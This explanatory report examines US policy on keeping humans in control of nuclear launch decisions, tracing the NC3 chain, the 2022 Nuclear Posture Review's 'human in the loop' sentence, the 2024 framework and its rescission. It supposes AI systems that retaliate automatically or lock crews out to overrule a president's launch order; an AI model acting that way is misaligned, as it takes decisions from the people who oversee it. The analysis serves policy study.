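# Human control over the use of nuclear weapons: US policy on AI and the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

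## How a US nuclear order is given, and where AI could enter

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). The statement covers only the leader's decision, which is one step in a process that begins with sensors and ends with launch crews. How much does human control over that decision achieve if software does much of the work before and after it?

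US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, procedures and links that detect a nuclear attack and carry an order from the president to the forces. It grew piece by piece from the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. All of them serve what *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as an "always/never" requirement. The military must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. These demands conflict because nearly every safeguard against an accidental or unauthorized launch slows an authorized one or adds a way for it to fail.

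### Sole authority

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, which the government calls nuclear employment. Specialists call this power sole authority. It rests largely on policy tradition, although officials often cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. In *All the King's Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists traces it to a paper the National Security Council adopted in 1948, which left the decision to the president. The Department of Defense restates the rule in its standing directive on nuclear safety, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). In practice, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports, presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to military commanders in advance, and the government rolled back that delegation at the end of the Cold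 War.

A president may ask for advice before ordering a nuclear launch but doesn't need anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The president also doesn't have to wait for an enemy to strike, because the United States has never adopted a policy of no first use.

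### From warning to launch

The chain is easiest to follow in the case that shaped its design, a surprise attack by long-range missiles from Russia.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars, in places including Alaska, Greenland and Britain, then track the missile in the middle of its flight. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Officers therefore trust a warning most when both support it.

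*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, divides the next stage into four steps. In surveillance, the sensor network collects and reports events. In correlation, analysts and their systems combine those reports with intelligence. In warning, officers check automated displays and confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. In assessment, the question is whether an attack is in progress, and for North America the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, makes that judgment. The commander therefore already relies on information that computers assemble and people confirm.

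If the assessment points to an attack, an emergency conference links the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders. The head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options and their consequences. But Blair reports that during exercises and real incidents involving North Korea and others, key advisers often did not receive notice in time, and sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the STRATCOM commander.

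The options come from the "football", a satchel that a military aide keeps close to the president. It holds prepared war plans and a one-page graphic summary of the major choices. Blair writes that it holds no communications equipment, but the Congressional Research Service describes the president communicating through it. The president can pick a prepared plan or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for another.

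Those plans are the product of long calculation in peacetime. Military staffs nominate targets, engineers model how each structure would respond to a blast, and planners estimate the damage that a given weapon would do. Their central figure is damage expectancy:

DE = PD × PA, where PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

PD is the probability that a weapon causes at least the required damage if it arrives and detonates. PA, the probability of arrival, is the product of the weapon system's reliability, its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, and its chance of getting through defenses. If each of the four factors is 0.9, for illustration, damage expectancy is about 0.66. A president who looks at a one-page menu in a crisis therefore relies on many earlier estimates without seeing them.

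Once the president chooses an option, staff in the Pentagon's war room ask for proof of identity. The president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which takes a few seconds to check. The staff have been listening to the conference and have already begun preparing the order. Within a couple of minutes, they send it directly to the launch crews over several channels as a coded emergency action message. According to Blair, the message is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code that unlocks the weapons, and an authentication code that must match one in the crew's safe.

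Crews in the underground launch centers can finish their checklist in little more than a minute, and as many as 400 Minuteman missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines need about 15 minutes to launch, and bombers would take about eight hours to come within range. If the crews on the ground cannot act, officers aboard an E-6B aircraft can launch the silo missiles from the air. STRATCOM could try to send a termination order, but Blair judges that it would almost certainly arrive too late.

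### The two-person rule and the locks on weapons

The two-person rule is the best-known safeguard against a lone individual gaining access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense sets it out in *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. Both must be certified under a program that screens for reliability, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other takes a wrong or unauthorized step. Engineers applied the same idea to launch equipment. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that launching the Titan II, an older missile, required turning two keys at once, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

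Codes are a second barrier. Missile, submarine and bomber crews cannot use their weapons without a code sent from outside with the order. Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

Inside the warhead, two switches called stronglinks keep electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. The first lets energy through only after it receives a unique signal that shows human intent. A person has to enter that signal, and designers may not store it in the weapon. The second lets energy through automatically when onboard sensors detect the expected flight path. US warhead design thus required human control well before anyone wrote such a requirement for AI.

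Crews can use these measures to confirm that they have received a valid order, but not to determine who composed it or whether the president had sound information. If the codes match, crews assume the order came from the president, although the war room and the alternate command posts hold every code in the message. A crew could not tell on its own whether officers or software had sent an order with those codes.

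### The minutes available

A long-range missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine near the coast might take 15. If a president wants to fire the silo missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, an option known as launch under attack, then detection, assessment, conference, decision, transmission and launch must all happen within that time.

The deadline for a decision falls some minutes before impact because the missiles also need time to get clear. A 1975 report by Project RAND, a research program for the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision (National Security Archive, 2019). By that estimate, an attack from Russia leaves roughly 23 minutes for every step through the decision, and an attack from a nearby submarine leaves eight.

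The president gets only the last part of the warning time. Published estimates of its length vary because they make different assumptions about how long assessment takes and how much margin the launch needs. The estimate from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, accounts only for the launch procedures. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* also subtracts the time it takes to establish that an attack is real.

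| Estimate by | Minutes | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 18 to 28 at most | Warning and decision together, after 12 minutes for submarine launch procedures or 2 for silo missiles |
| Congressional Research Service | Under 10 | The president absorbs the information, reviews options and decides |
| Blair | 6 or less | Deliberation and decision in some high-threat situations, after a briefing as short as 30 seconds |
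| Lewis | 2 to 3 at best | The president weighs options in a launch under attack |

No rule obliges the president to meet this deadline. Missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so the president can "ride out" the attack and retaliate later. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Blair doubts that presidents are as free to wait as the policy suggests. Exercises still put the president under pressure to authorize retaliation at once, and General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, described a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Defenders of the posture, as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, reply that even in the current security environment a president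 would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

The time pressure also applies to only one scenario. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks if nuclear use grew out of a conventional war or if the United States struck first. The case for faster software is strongest when a president intends to launch on warning and much weaker otherwise.

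### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation in weapons use three phrases to describe the human role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person chooses or authorizes the action. In 2012, the Department of Defense adopted a definition of this kind for weapons that need an operator to select and authorize specific targets. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

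Humans can be in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop in a nuclear chain. A missile crew that must unlock and fire its weapons is in the loop. If software transmitted launch orders automatically unless a duty officer cancelled them, that officer would be on the loop, with perhaps a few seconds to act. Some US weapons have a protection system that, without any human action, destroys critical components when it detects tampering.

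The phrase "in the loop" fits a single weapon better than it fits NC3. A gun or a drone has one action to authorize, but a nuclear order passes through many people, and a promise to keep a human "in the loop" does not specify which of them it means. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the costs and benefits of the technology, makes this objection to the existing commitments. They clearly cover the decision to launch, but it is unclear whether they also cover assessing early warning or recommending targets and operations.

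The process has three parts. Informing the decision covers everything from the first sensor reading to the options presented to the president. Making the decision is the president's choice of whether to use nuclear weapons and which option to order. Carrying it out runs from authenticating the president to the launch. The parts overlap slightly, since the war room drafts the order while the president is still talking, but most disputes about the human-control commitments are about which of the three a given text covers.

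### Where software could take part

Most computers in the nuclear enterprise run conventional software, which follows rules that programmers wrote. An engineer can, at least in principle, trace such a program from input to output and find out why it gave a particular result. A machine-learning system instead trains on example data, adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until they capture the patterns in the data, and then applies those numbers to new cases. It can outperform any rules a person could write, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it gave a particular output. Language models are machine-learning systems that train on huge quantities of text and produce text in reply. Developers also build them into agents, which carry out tasks across computer systems with little supervision.

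The table matches these kinds of software to the steps of the chain. "Could" marks a possibility rather than a known US practice, because governments have published very little about their use of AI in nuclear command.

| Step | Role | Conventional software | Machine learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and assess an attack | Informing | Displays missile events to officers today | Could filter out false tracks and merge sensor data | Could summarize intelligence reports |
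| Prepare and present options | Informing | Supports target and damage models | Could plan cruise missile routes or rank options | Could draft briefings and compare plans |
| Choose | Deciding | None | No serious proposal | No serious proposal |
| Authenticate and send the order | Executing | Could compare codes and format the message | Little to add where codes must match exactly | Could draft the message, with a risk of error |
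| Launch | Executing | Senses the flight path and opens the second stronglink | Could predict part failures beforehand | No evident use |

Almost all publicly known activity falls under informing. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track launches, while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. These are examples of decision-support software, which gathers, ranks or summarizes information, or proposes options, for a person who decides.

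Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Northrop Grumman project if missile warning counts as part of NC3, as it does for the Congressional Research Service. Dumbacher, who worked on the US commitment in government, says that most of the current modernization replaces analog equipment with digital and adds no machine learning, with likely exceptions in planning, intelligence data and early warning. Early warning is particularly difficult because developers would struggle to assemble good training data.

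Shanahan worries more about software that nobody regards as nuclear. An analyst might use a language model to answer a conventional military question. The answer might go into a broader assessment, which might then shape nuclear planning without any mention of the model. The officers who brief the president could then pass on the model's errors without knowing it. A rule that applied only to NC3 equipment would not cover such software.

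There is less disagreement about whether AI should decide to launch than about its other possible roles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* dismisses the picture of a chatbot with the launch codes as a caricature, since no serious proposal would give a computer that decision.

Machines already carry the messages and operate the weapons when an order is executed. People serve mainly as checks at this stage, through requirements for two officers, matching codes and a signal that a person must enter. Replacing them with software would save little time in the silos, where the checklist takes about a minute, and would remove the last people who could notice that something is wrong. One obstacle is the 2013 directive, which requires the military to certify software, procedures and personnel as able to perform their functions safely before any operation with nuclear weapons. The directive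 contains no test specific to machine learning.

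## What the executive branch's human-control rule says and covers

Officials describe human control over nuclear use as long-standing US policy, but its fullest public version dates from October 2022. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of the Biden administration's nuclear policy, contains one sentence on the subject. It commits the United States, "in all cases", to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Unlike the Lima statement, it also covers the actions that inform that decision and carry it out.

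### How the wording changed

The human-control rule began as a recommendation about launch authority alone. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, presents this as existing policy and cites a 2020 Pentagon handbook that requires the president's explicit authorization. The commissioners wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review and hoped it would reduce other countries' fear of a surprise strike by an AI-enabled system. They accepted AI in other parts of the launch process, and a footnote recommends it for early warning and for combining data from several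 sensors, which could expose a false detection.

Arms control specialists had called for wider human control, covering all decisions involving nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. They also proposed automated "tripwires" that would stop a command system from taking an escalatory step until a person approved it.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, Chris McGuire describes how the idea entered government. McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department staff found the idea strange because they could not see why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire says the sentence "slipped into the review" almost because they had bigger matters to deal with.

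The published sentence covered much more than the commission had asked for. The wider wording was already public in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper dated 29 July that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the August review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The joint paper came out about three months before the Pentagon published the US review, although Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council and the other official in the ChinaTalk interview, remembers Britain and France adopting their versions after the review.

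The wording changed again in October 2024, when the government issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* under NSM-25, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI. The framework barred defense, intelligence and other national security agencies from certain uses of AI, and the last prohibition on its list concerned nuclear weapons. The table shows the parts of each version.

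| Text | Human role | Decisions | Supporting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | "must only be made by humans" | "decisions to authorize nuclear weapons employment" | None |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement" | "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" |
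| U.S. Department of Defense, October 2022 | "maintain a human 'in the loop'" | "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" |
| 2024 framework | No use of AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" | "decisions by the President to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" | "actions critical to informing and executing" |

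The largest change came between 2021 and 2022, when the words "informing and executing" extended the commitment from the decision itself to the steps that inform it and carry it out. The 2022 sentence does not mention AI, and it appears in a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized use, after remarks on alert levels and sensors. It therefore applies equally to conventional software or a mechanical device that replaces a person.

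The framework turned the promise into a prohibition, and agencies could not obtain a waiver from it, as Liang reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024). In other respects the new clause was narrower. It applied only to the parts of a system that relied on AI, and it prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" remove the human. The 2022 sentence requires a person to be there, regardless of intent. Under the new clause, an agency could have installed software for the sake of speed, found that its officers had nothing left to decide, and argued that it never meant to remove them. The verb "remove" created a similar difficulty with new functions, because a program that combines sensor data in a way no person ever did does not remove anyone.

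The 2024 clause omits the word "all", which probably made no difference, because "actions critical to" a decision still covers each such action. The framework let agencies examine some systems they were not allowed to use, because it did not govern vendor evaluations before a purchase, research with no particular agency application in mind, or required tests run under controlled conditions.

The Trump administration rescinded the framework in June 2026. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is still the most recent formal one, because the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The 2022 review's sentence on human control is therefore the best basis for working out what the rule covers.

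### The sentence phrase by phrase

The review does not define the terms in the sentence or name an office to interpret them. The president could settle any dispute, but most questions would go to other officials first, and the phrase in doubt would determine which ones.

The sentence requires a "human in the loop" for critical actions. An officer who can only cancel what the system does is "on the loop", which is not enough. The sentence does not specify the human's rank or training, how long they have to think, or whether they can see any evidence besides the machine's output.

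The Pentagon avoids the word "loop" in Directive 3000.09, its 2023 policy on autonomy in other weapon systems. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped draft the directive, as saying that the drafters deliberately left the word out because it wrongly implies that a person oversees a weapon continuously from launch to impact. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Also in 2023, a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for much the same reason.

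If either phrase required supervision until impact, every ballistic missile would break the rule, because nobody steers one after launch. For nuclear weapons, "in the loop" must therefore require less than that. The Pentagon's policy office would be the natural place to define the requirement, since it is responsible for the directive and its head is leading the 2026 strategy review.

The word "critical" in "all actions critical to" excludes minor actions, but the review gives no test for deciding which actions are critical. One possible test is whether the president could decide, or the forces could act, without the action. By that test, a single radar's warning is not critical if satellites and other radars detect the same attack. Engineers deliberately build in such redundancy, and the more they add, the fewer actions the rule would cover.

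Another test is whether an error could change the outcome. That would cover far more, since a false track from one sensor could matter a great deal at the wrong moment. The command that operates each system would probably make the first judgment, so it might decide whether the rule applies to software it wants. In May 2026 the United States restated the commitment, and the version quoted by the Arms Control Association omits the words "all actions critical to". The omission could widen the rule, or the drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence.

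**"Informing."** In the same review, the U.S. Department of Defense lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control. Three of them plainly inform the president: detecting and characterizing an attack, planning, and holding the conference at which the president decides. It is less clear whether "informing" also covers the earlier work behind a briefing or war plan, such as intelligence reports that analysts may use software to write, or damage estimates that may be years old.

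Some uses of AI would influence a president's advisers well before any crisis. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, recommends using language models to study how a conflict might escalate. Such a study could affect what an adviser tells the president years later, but few people would call the model's output an action critical to informing the president's decision on nuclear use. Intelligence agencies supply much of the material that informs advisers, so the secretary of defense could not settle every case alone. Disagreements between departments would normally go to the National Security Council.

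**"Executing"** covers a fourth function on the list, receiving and carrying out presidential orders, which includes authenticating the president, sending the message and launching the weapon. The review does not establish whether execution ends at launch or continues until the warhead detonates. The officials who certify nuclear systems under the 2013 safety directive would probably be the first to face this question, when asked to approve new equipment.

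The fifth function, managing and directing the forces, fits neither "informing" nor "executing" well. If software sent submarines to sea and put bombers on alert in a crisis, those actions would prepare for a decision without informing or executing one. The rule might not apply to them, even if an adversary took them as a sign of attack.

The phrase "decisions by the President" includes decisions by a successor who has lawfully become president. It does not mention delegation, which presidents used during the Cold War. If a president authorized commanders in advance, a commander's launch order would rest on an earlier presidential decision. It is unclear whether the rule would then require a human in the loop for the information the commander used. The joint paper's phrase "sovereign decisions" would cover that case more easily. A president who delegated this authority would also have to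 decide how the rule applied to the delegation.

The commitment covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The framework's use of "or" instead of "and" made it clearer that each counts separately. Much of a nuclear war would happen between those two points, and the phrase does not obviously cover a pause or a change of targets. It is also unclear whether "initiate" means the first nuclear strike of a war or every new strike.

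McGuire thinks a human must make the initial decision. After that, McGuire told ChinaTalk, "all bets are off", and AI would probably make many decisions, perhaps even some about further nuclear use. The words "in all cases" count against that reading because they contain no exception for a war already under way. The president approves the guidance for using nuclear weapons, and the secretary of defense approves the plans written under it, so an answer would have to appear in those documents.

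### Seven imagined systems

The government has not published rulings on particular systems, so the verdicts below are inferences from the 2022 sentence. They depend on whether an action is critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use and, if it is, whether the action waits for a person. France, the United Kingdom and the United States described their commitment as consistent with long-standing policy, so an interpretation under which today's equipment already breaks the rule is probably wrong.

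| Imagined system | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning classifier that alerts officers | Allowed | Its alerts reach the president with no officer's assessment |
| Tool that drafts strike options for planners | Allowed | Its options reach the president with no review |
| Relay that carries the launch message | Allowed | It writes or alters the order |
| Automatic retaliation after communications are lost | Barred | A person must still choose to launch |
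| Route planning for a missile already ordered to launch | Allowed | It may pick a different target |
| Uncrewed nuclear carrier | Unclear | People must authenticate the order and release each weapon |
| Software that could call off a strike | Unclear | It only pauses the strike until a person decides |

A missile-warning classifier performs a critical function by almost any definition, but the rule allows it as long as the NORAD commander judges whether an attack is in progress. The commission recommended this kind of use, and McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong.

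Officers confirm the alerts they see, but if the classifier rejects a real missile as a false track, no person has authorized that rejection. A strict interpretation would require someone to approve every rejected track, which might defeat the purpose of the filter. A second tier of rules in the 2024 framework probably suited this problem better. It classed AI as "high-impact" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant national security risks. Agencies then had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence.

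The rule also allows a tool that drafts strike options. The 2022 review calls for "advanced decision support technology", so it almost certainly wasn't meant to exclude such tools. Vaddi says that in a nuclear war, one might work out which targets other strikes had already destroyed and which mattered little to the president's aim. Planners who read the options and adopt them are in the loop, even if they never see the ones the software rejected. If the tool also estimated civilian casualties, a separate clause of the framework would have required rigorous testing and trained people to oversee the estimates.

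The relay of launch orders shows why nobody can apply the rule quite literally. Every link that carries an order may be critical to executing it, yet machines already pass messages between the war room and the launch crews without a person approving each transmission. The rule must therefore permit some automation between human steps, which would include software that routes messages around damaged links. But if software composed the order, an officer would have to approve the final text, because crews could not detect a changed war plan or launch time if the codes still matched.

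Similar reasoning applies to route planning. Missiles already steer without human input after launch, and a missile that takes a new route around air defenses still carries out the same order against the same target. But a program that could select another target would take over part of the president's decision.

Automatic retaliation is the clearest violation, although the wording fits it awkwardly. Suppose sensors detect nuclear explosions, every link to the president fails, and software then fires the missiles. If the president ordered this response in advance, machines alone are executing a presidential decision, which the sentence forbids. If the president gave no such order, there is no presidential decision to inform or execute, so the sentence, read literally, does not apply. The older requirement that the president explicitly authorize nuclear use would still bar the launch.

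An uncrewed aircraft or submarine could carry a nuclear weapon without making decisions about its use. If two officers on the ground had to authenticate the order and send an unlocking code, they would be in the loop. Vaddi raises a harder case, in which the president approves one broad option and autonomous systems already in the region attack their assigned targets without separate approval for each strike. Vaddi says that no US nuclear delivery system has this capability today, but that somebody may see benefits in it in 30 years.

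The president's single approval arguably puts a human in the loop for the whole operation. But each release of a weapon could also count as an action critical to executing the decision, and so need its own human. McGuire would draw a bright line against fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems for the foreseeable future, but calls it possibly "another bright line", which suggests that the existing rule does not clearly prohibit such systems. The framework left this question open because it referred AI in autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

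Software that can call off a strike carries risks, although some US weapons already disable themselves when they detect tampering. If a program flagged a launch order as based on a false alarm and locked the crews out, it would overrule the president, and an enemy who learned how to trigger it could disarm the United States. The review treats decisions to end nuclear use the same way as decisions to begin it, which suggests that a person should make this choice. But in this case the president has not decided to terminate, so the literal wording may not cover the program. A tripwire of the kind that arms control specialists proposed to the commission would avoid the problem, since it would hold the order only until a person approved it.

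### How much does "informing" add?

The argument that the rule is broad rests on the word "informing". A rule about the launch decision alone would change little, since no serious proposal would hand that decision to a computer. "Informing" is the only word in the sentence that extends the rule to warning, intelligence and planning, where most of the known AI projects are. The surrounding paragraph supports taking the word seriously, because in it the U.S. Department of Defense describes safeguards against "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch". A president acting on bad information can order a launch even with every code and procedure in place. Human checks on the information might prevent that mistake, which human control over the decision alone would not.

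Skeptics can reply that "critical" and "in the loop" remove most of the coverage that "informing" adds. Officials can decide that a particular tool is not critical. If they decide that it is, they can satisfy the rule by having one officer approve its output, even if that officer has only seconds to look and nothing to compare it with. The drafting history also favors a narrow interpretation. McGuire emphasizes the decision to use nuclear weapons and wants AI "throughout our NC3 complex". General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, similarly said in remarks that Saalman quotes that AI can inform people "faster and more efficiently" but must never make the decisions for them.

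The skeptics' objection is weaker when applied to "executing". A launch depends on separate human acts, such as checking a code or turning a key, and an inspector with access could tell whether software had replaced one of them. There is also little pressure to replace them. Peters, who favors AI for studying escalation, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions and execution would probably outweigh the benefits.

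The skeptics are largely right about "informing". The sentence does rule out a fully automatic channel from the sensors to the president, but software could still do nearly all the work of detecting an attack and preparing a response, provided a person approved the result at each critical step. Scharre and Depp (2026) likewise write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that much work remains on the American commitment. The government could start by naming the judgments that software may not make, such as the NORAD commander's assessment that an attack is in progress. Classified guidance may already do so, but the public versions of the rule name only the president.

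## Which US rules bind, and which were withdrawn

As of mid-October 2026, no US law prohibited the use of AI to launch a nuclear weapon. The 2024 framework came closest to a ban, but President Trump rescinded it less than 20 months after it was issued. The commitment to human control is now based on the previous administration's policy review, a restatement to other governments in May 2026, and a sentence of law about what AI "should not" do. An official who did not follow any one of these might have to answer to superiors or Congress, but probably not to a court.

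### The force of each kind of text

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is a statement of intent. Officials follow it because their superiors expect them to, and those superiors can allow exceptions without a formal waiver. The president or the secretary of defense can drop any part of it without asking Congress.

A presidential memorandum is an order to the agencies, so an official who ignores it disobeys the president. But a later president can revoke it immediately with a signature. Outsiders also cannot enforce a memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25, ends with a standard clause stating that no one has a right to enforce it in court.

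A statement of policy in a statute is harder to remove, since only another law can repeal it. But courts usually use such statements to help interpret other provisions. If the statement contains no specific duty or penalty, a judge or auditor has little to apply.

A statutory prohibition makes the act itself unlawful. Lawsuits over nuclear command would still be rare, because hardly anyone could show that a secret system had harmed them. Most enforcement would happen inside the Pentagon, where lawyers review new weapons and contracting officers decide what they may buy. A prohibition would also matter to the officers in the launch chain, who must refuse illegal orders, including an order to connect a banned system.

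| Kind of text | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy review | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | President or secretary of defense | Their own chain of command | None needed |
| Presidential memorandum and its guidance | NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, both rescinded | President | President and agency heads | None for the framework's prohibitions |
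| Department directive | Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of defense | Officials who approve weapons | Deputy secretary of defense |
| Statutory statement of policy | Section 1638 | Congress, by a new law | Congress, through hearings and budgets | None mentioned |
| Statutory prohibition | The Senate committee's 2027 clause, if enacted | Congress, by a new law | Pentagon lawyers, auditors and Congress, rarely courts | Only if the law provides one |

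Congress can repeal a statutory rule by passing a new law, which the president can normally veto. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A president can therefore help protect a statutory rule but cannot repeal one alone.

### The restatement of May 2026

The Trump administration repeated the commitment to human control shortly before it rescinded the framework. In a national report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

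Like the 2022 sentence, this one has no exception for wartime, and it covers the steps that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. Dropping the phrase "all actions critical to" could widen the rule or narrow it. The 2022 wording requires a person for each critical action, while a promise of "a human" for "informing" a decision might be met by only one officer somewhere between the sensors and the president.

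The words "initiate or terminate" match the 2024 framework rather than the 2022 review, so the drafters may well have worked from the framework. The president withdrew that framework within weeks.

In a national report, a country tells other governments its policy. The report creates no treaty obligation, and the next one can differ. Other governments can quote the promise to American diplomats, but they can do little else to enforce it. The Arms Control Association's factsheet on these commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, contains no later American restatement of it. The United States told the conference that it routinely publishes its nuclear policies, most recently in the 2026 National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy.

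### What NSPM-11 removed

Section 3(f) of the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The memorandum does not list the guidance, but the 2024 framework is the obvious example because the government issued it under NSM-25. The rescission ended the one nuclear prohibition that agencies could not waive, along with the framework's testing and training rules for "high-impact" AI.

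The nuclear prohibition seems to have been withdrawn because it was in the same document as rules that the administration disliked. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no nuclear clause, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends the rescission of NSM-25 on non-nuclear grounds, calling it outdated and objecting to its "ideological mandates". Critics also focused on other matters. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, emphasizes the loss of protections for civil rights and privacy.

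Some general terms in NSPM-11 could still apply to nuclear systems. AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An officer who watches a system and can step in would satisfy that definition, so it requires only a human on the loop. The definition of "chain of command" offers more support for human control because it refers to a "properly designated succession of individuals", which excludes software. But using a program to carry out a president's order without further human involvement would arguably be consistent with the chain of command, since the authority came from a person.

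NSPM-11 also requires AI to operate in accordance with applicable laws, policies and guidance. Section 1638 is an applicable law, and the 2022 review is arguably still an applicable policy. The review came out two years before NSM-25, and the 2013 directive on nuclear safety is older still, so they can hardly be guidance associated with that memorandum. However, NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon and other agencies to update all their relevant policies to fit it and to review them every year, so the Pentagon could revise both documents.

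The president gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce three replacements:

- a revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons
- a governance policy for AI in national security systems
- a classified annex on sensitive matters.

The governance policy is supposed to resemble the rules for systems outside national security as far as appropriate. Those rules are of little use for nuclear launch, so a successor to the framework's nuclear clause would fit more naturally in the annex. A classified clause could bind officials as firmly as a public one, but other governments could not cite it and Congress could discuss it only in closed session. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish the other two documents either, so the absence of a public nuclear rule would not prove that no rule exists. The administration could also restate the commitment in the less formal nuclear strategy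 review that the Pentagon began in 2026.

### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

Directive 3000.09 was the Pentagon's main public rule on autonomy in weapons when the president ordered its revision. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the directive's two-stage review. Before formal development begins, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before the military fields it, the weapon needs approval again from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman, and also from the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

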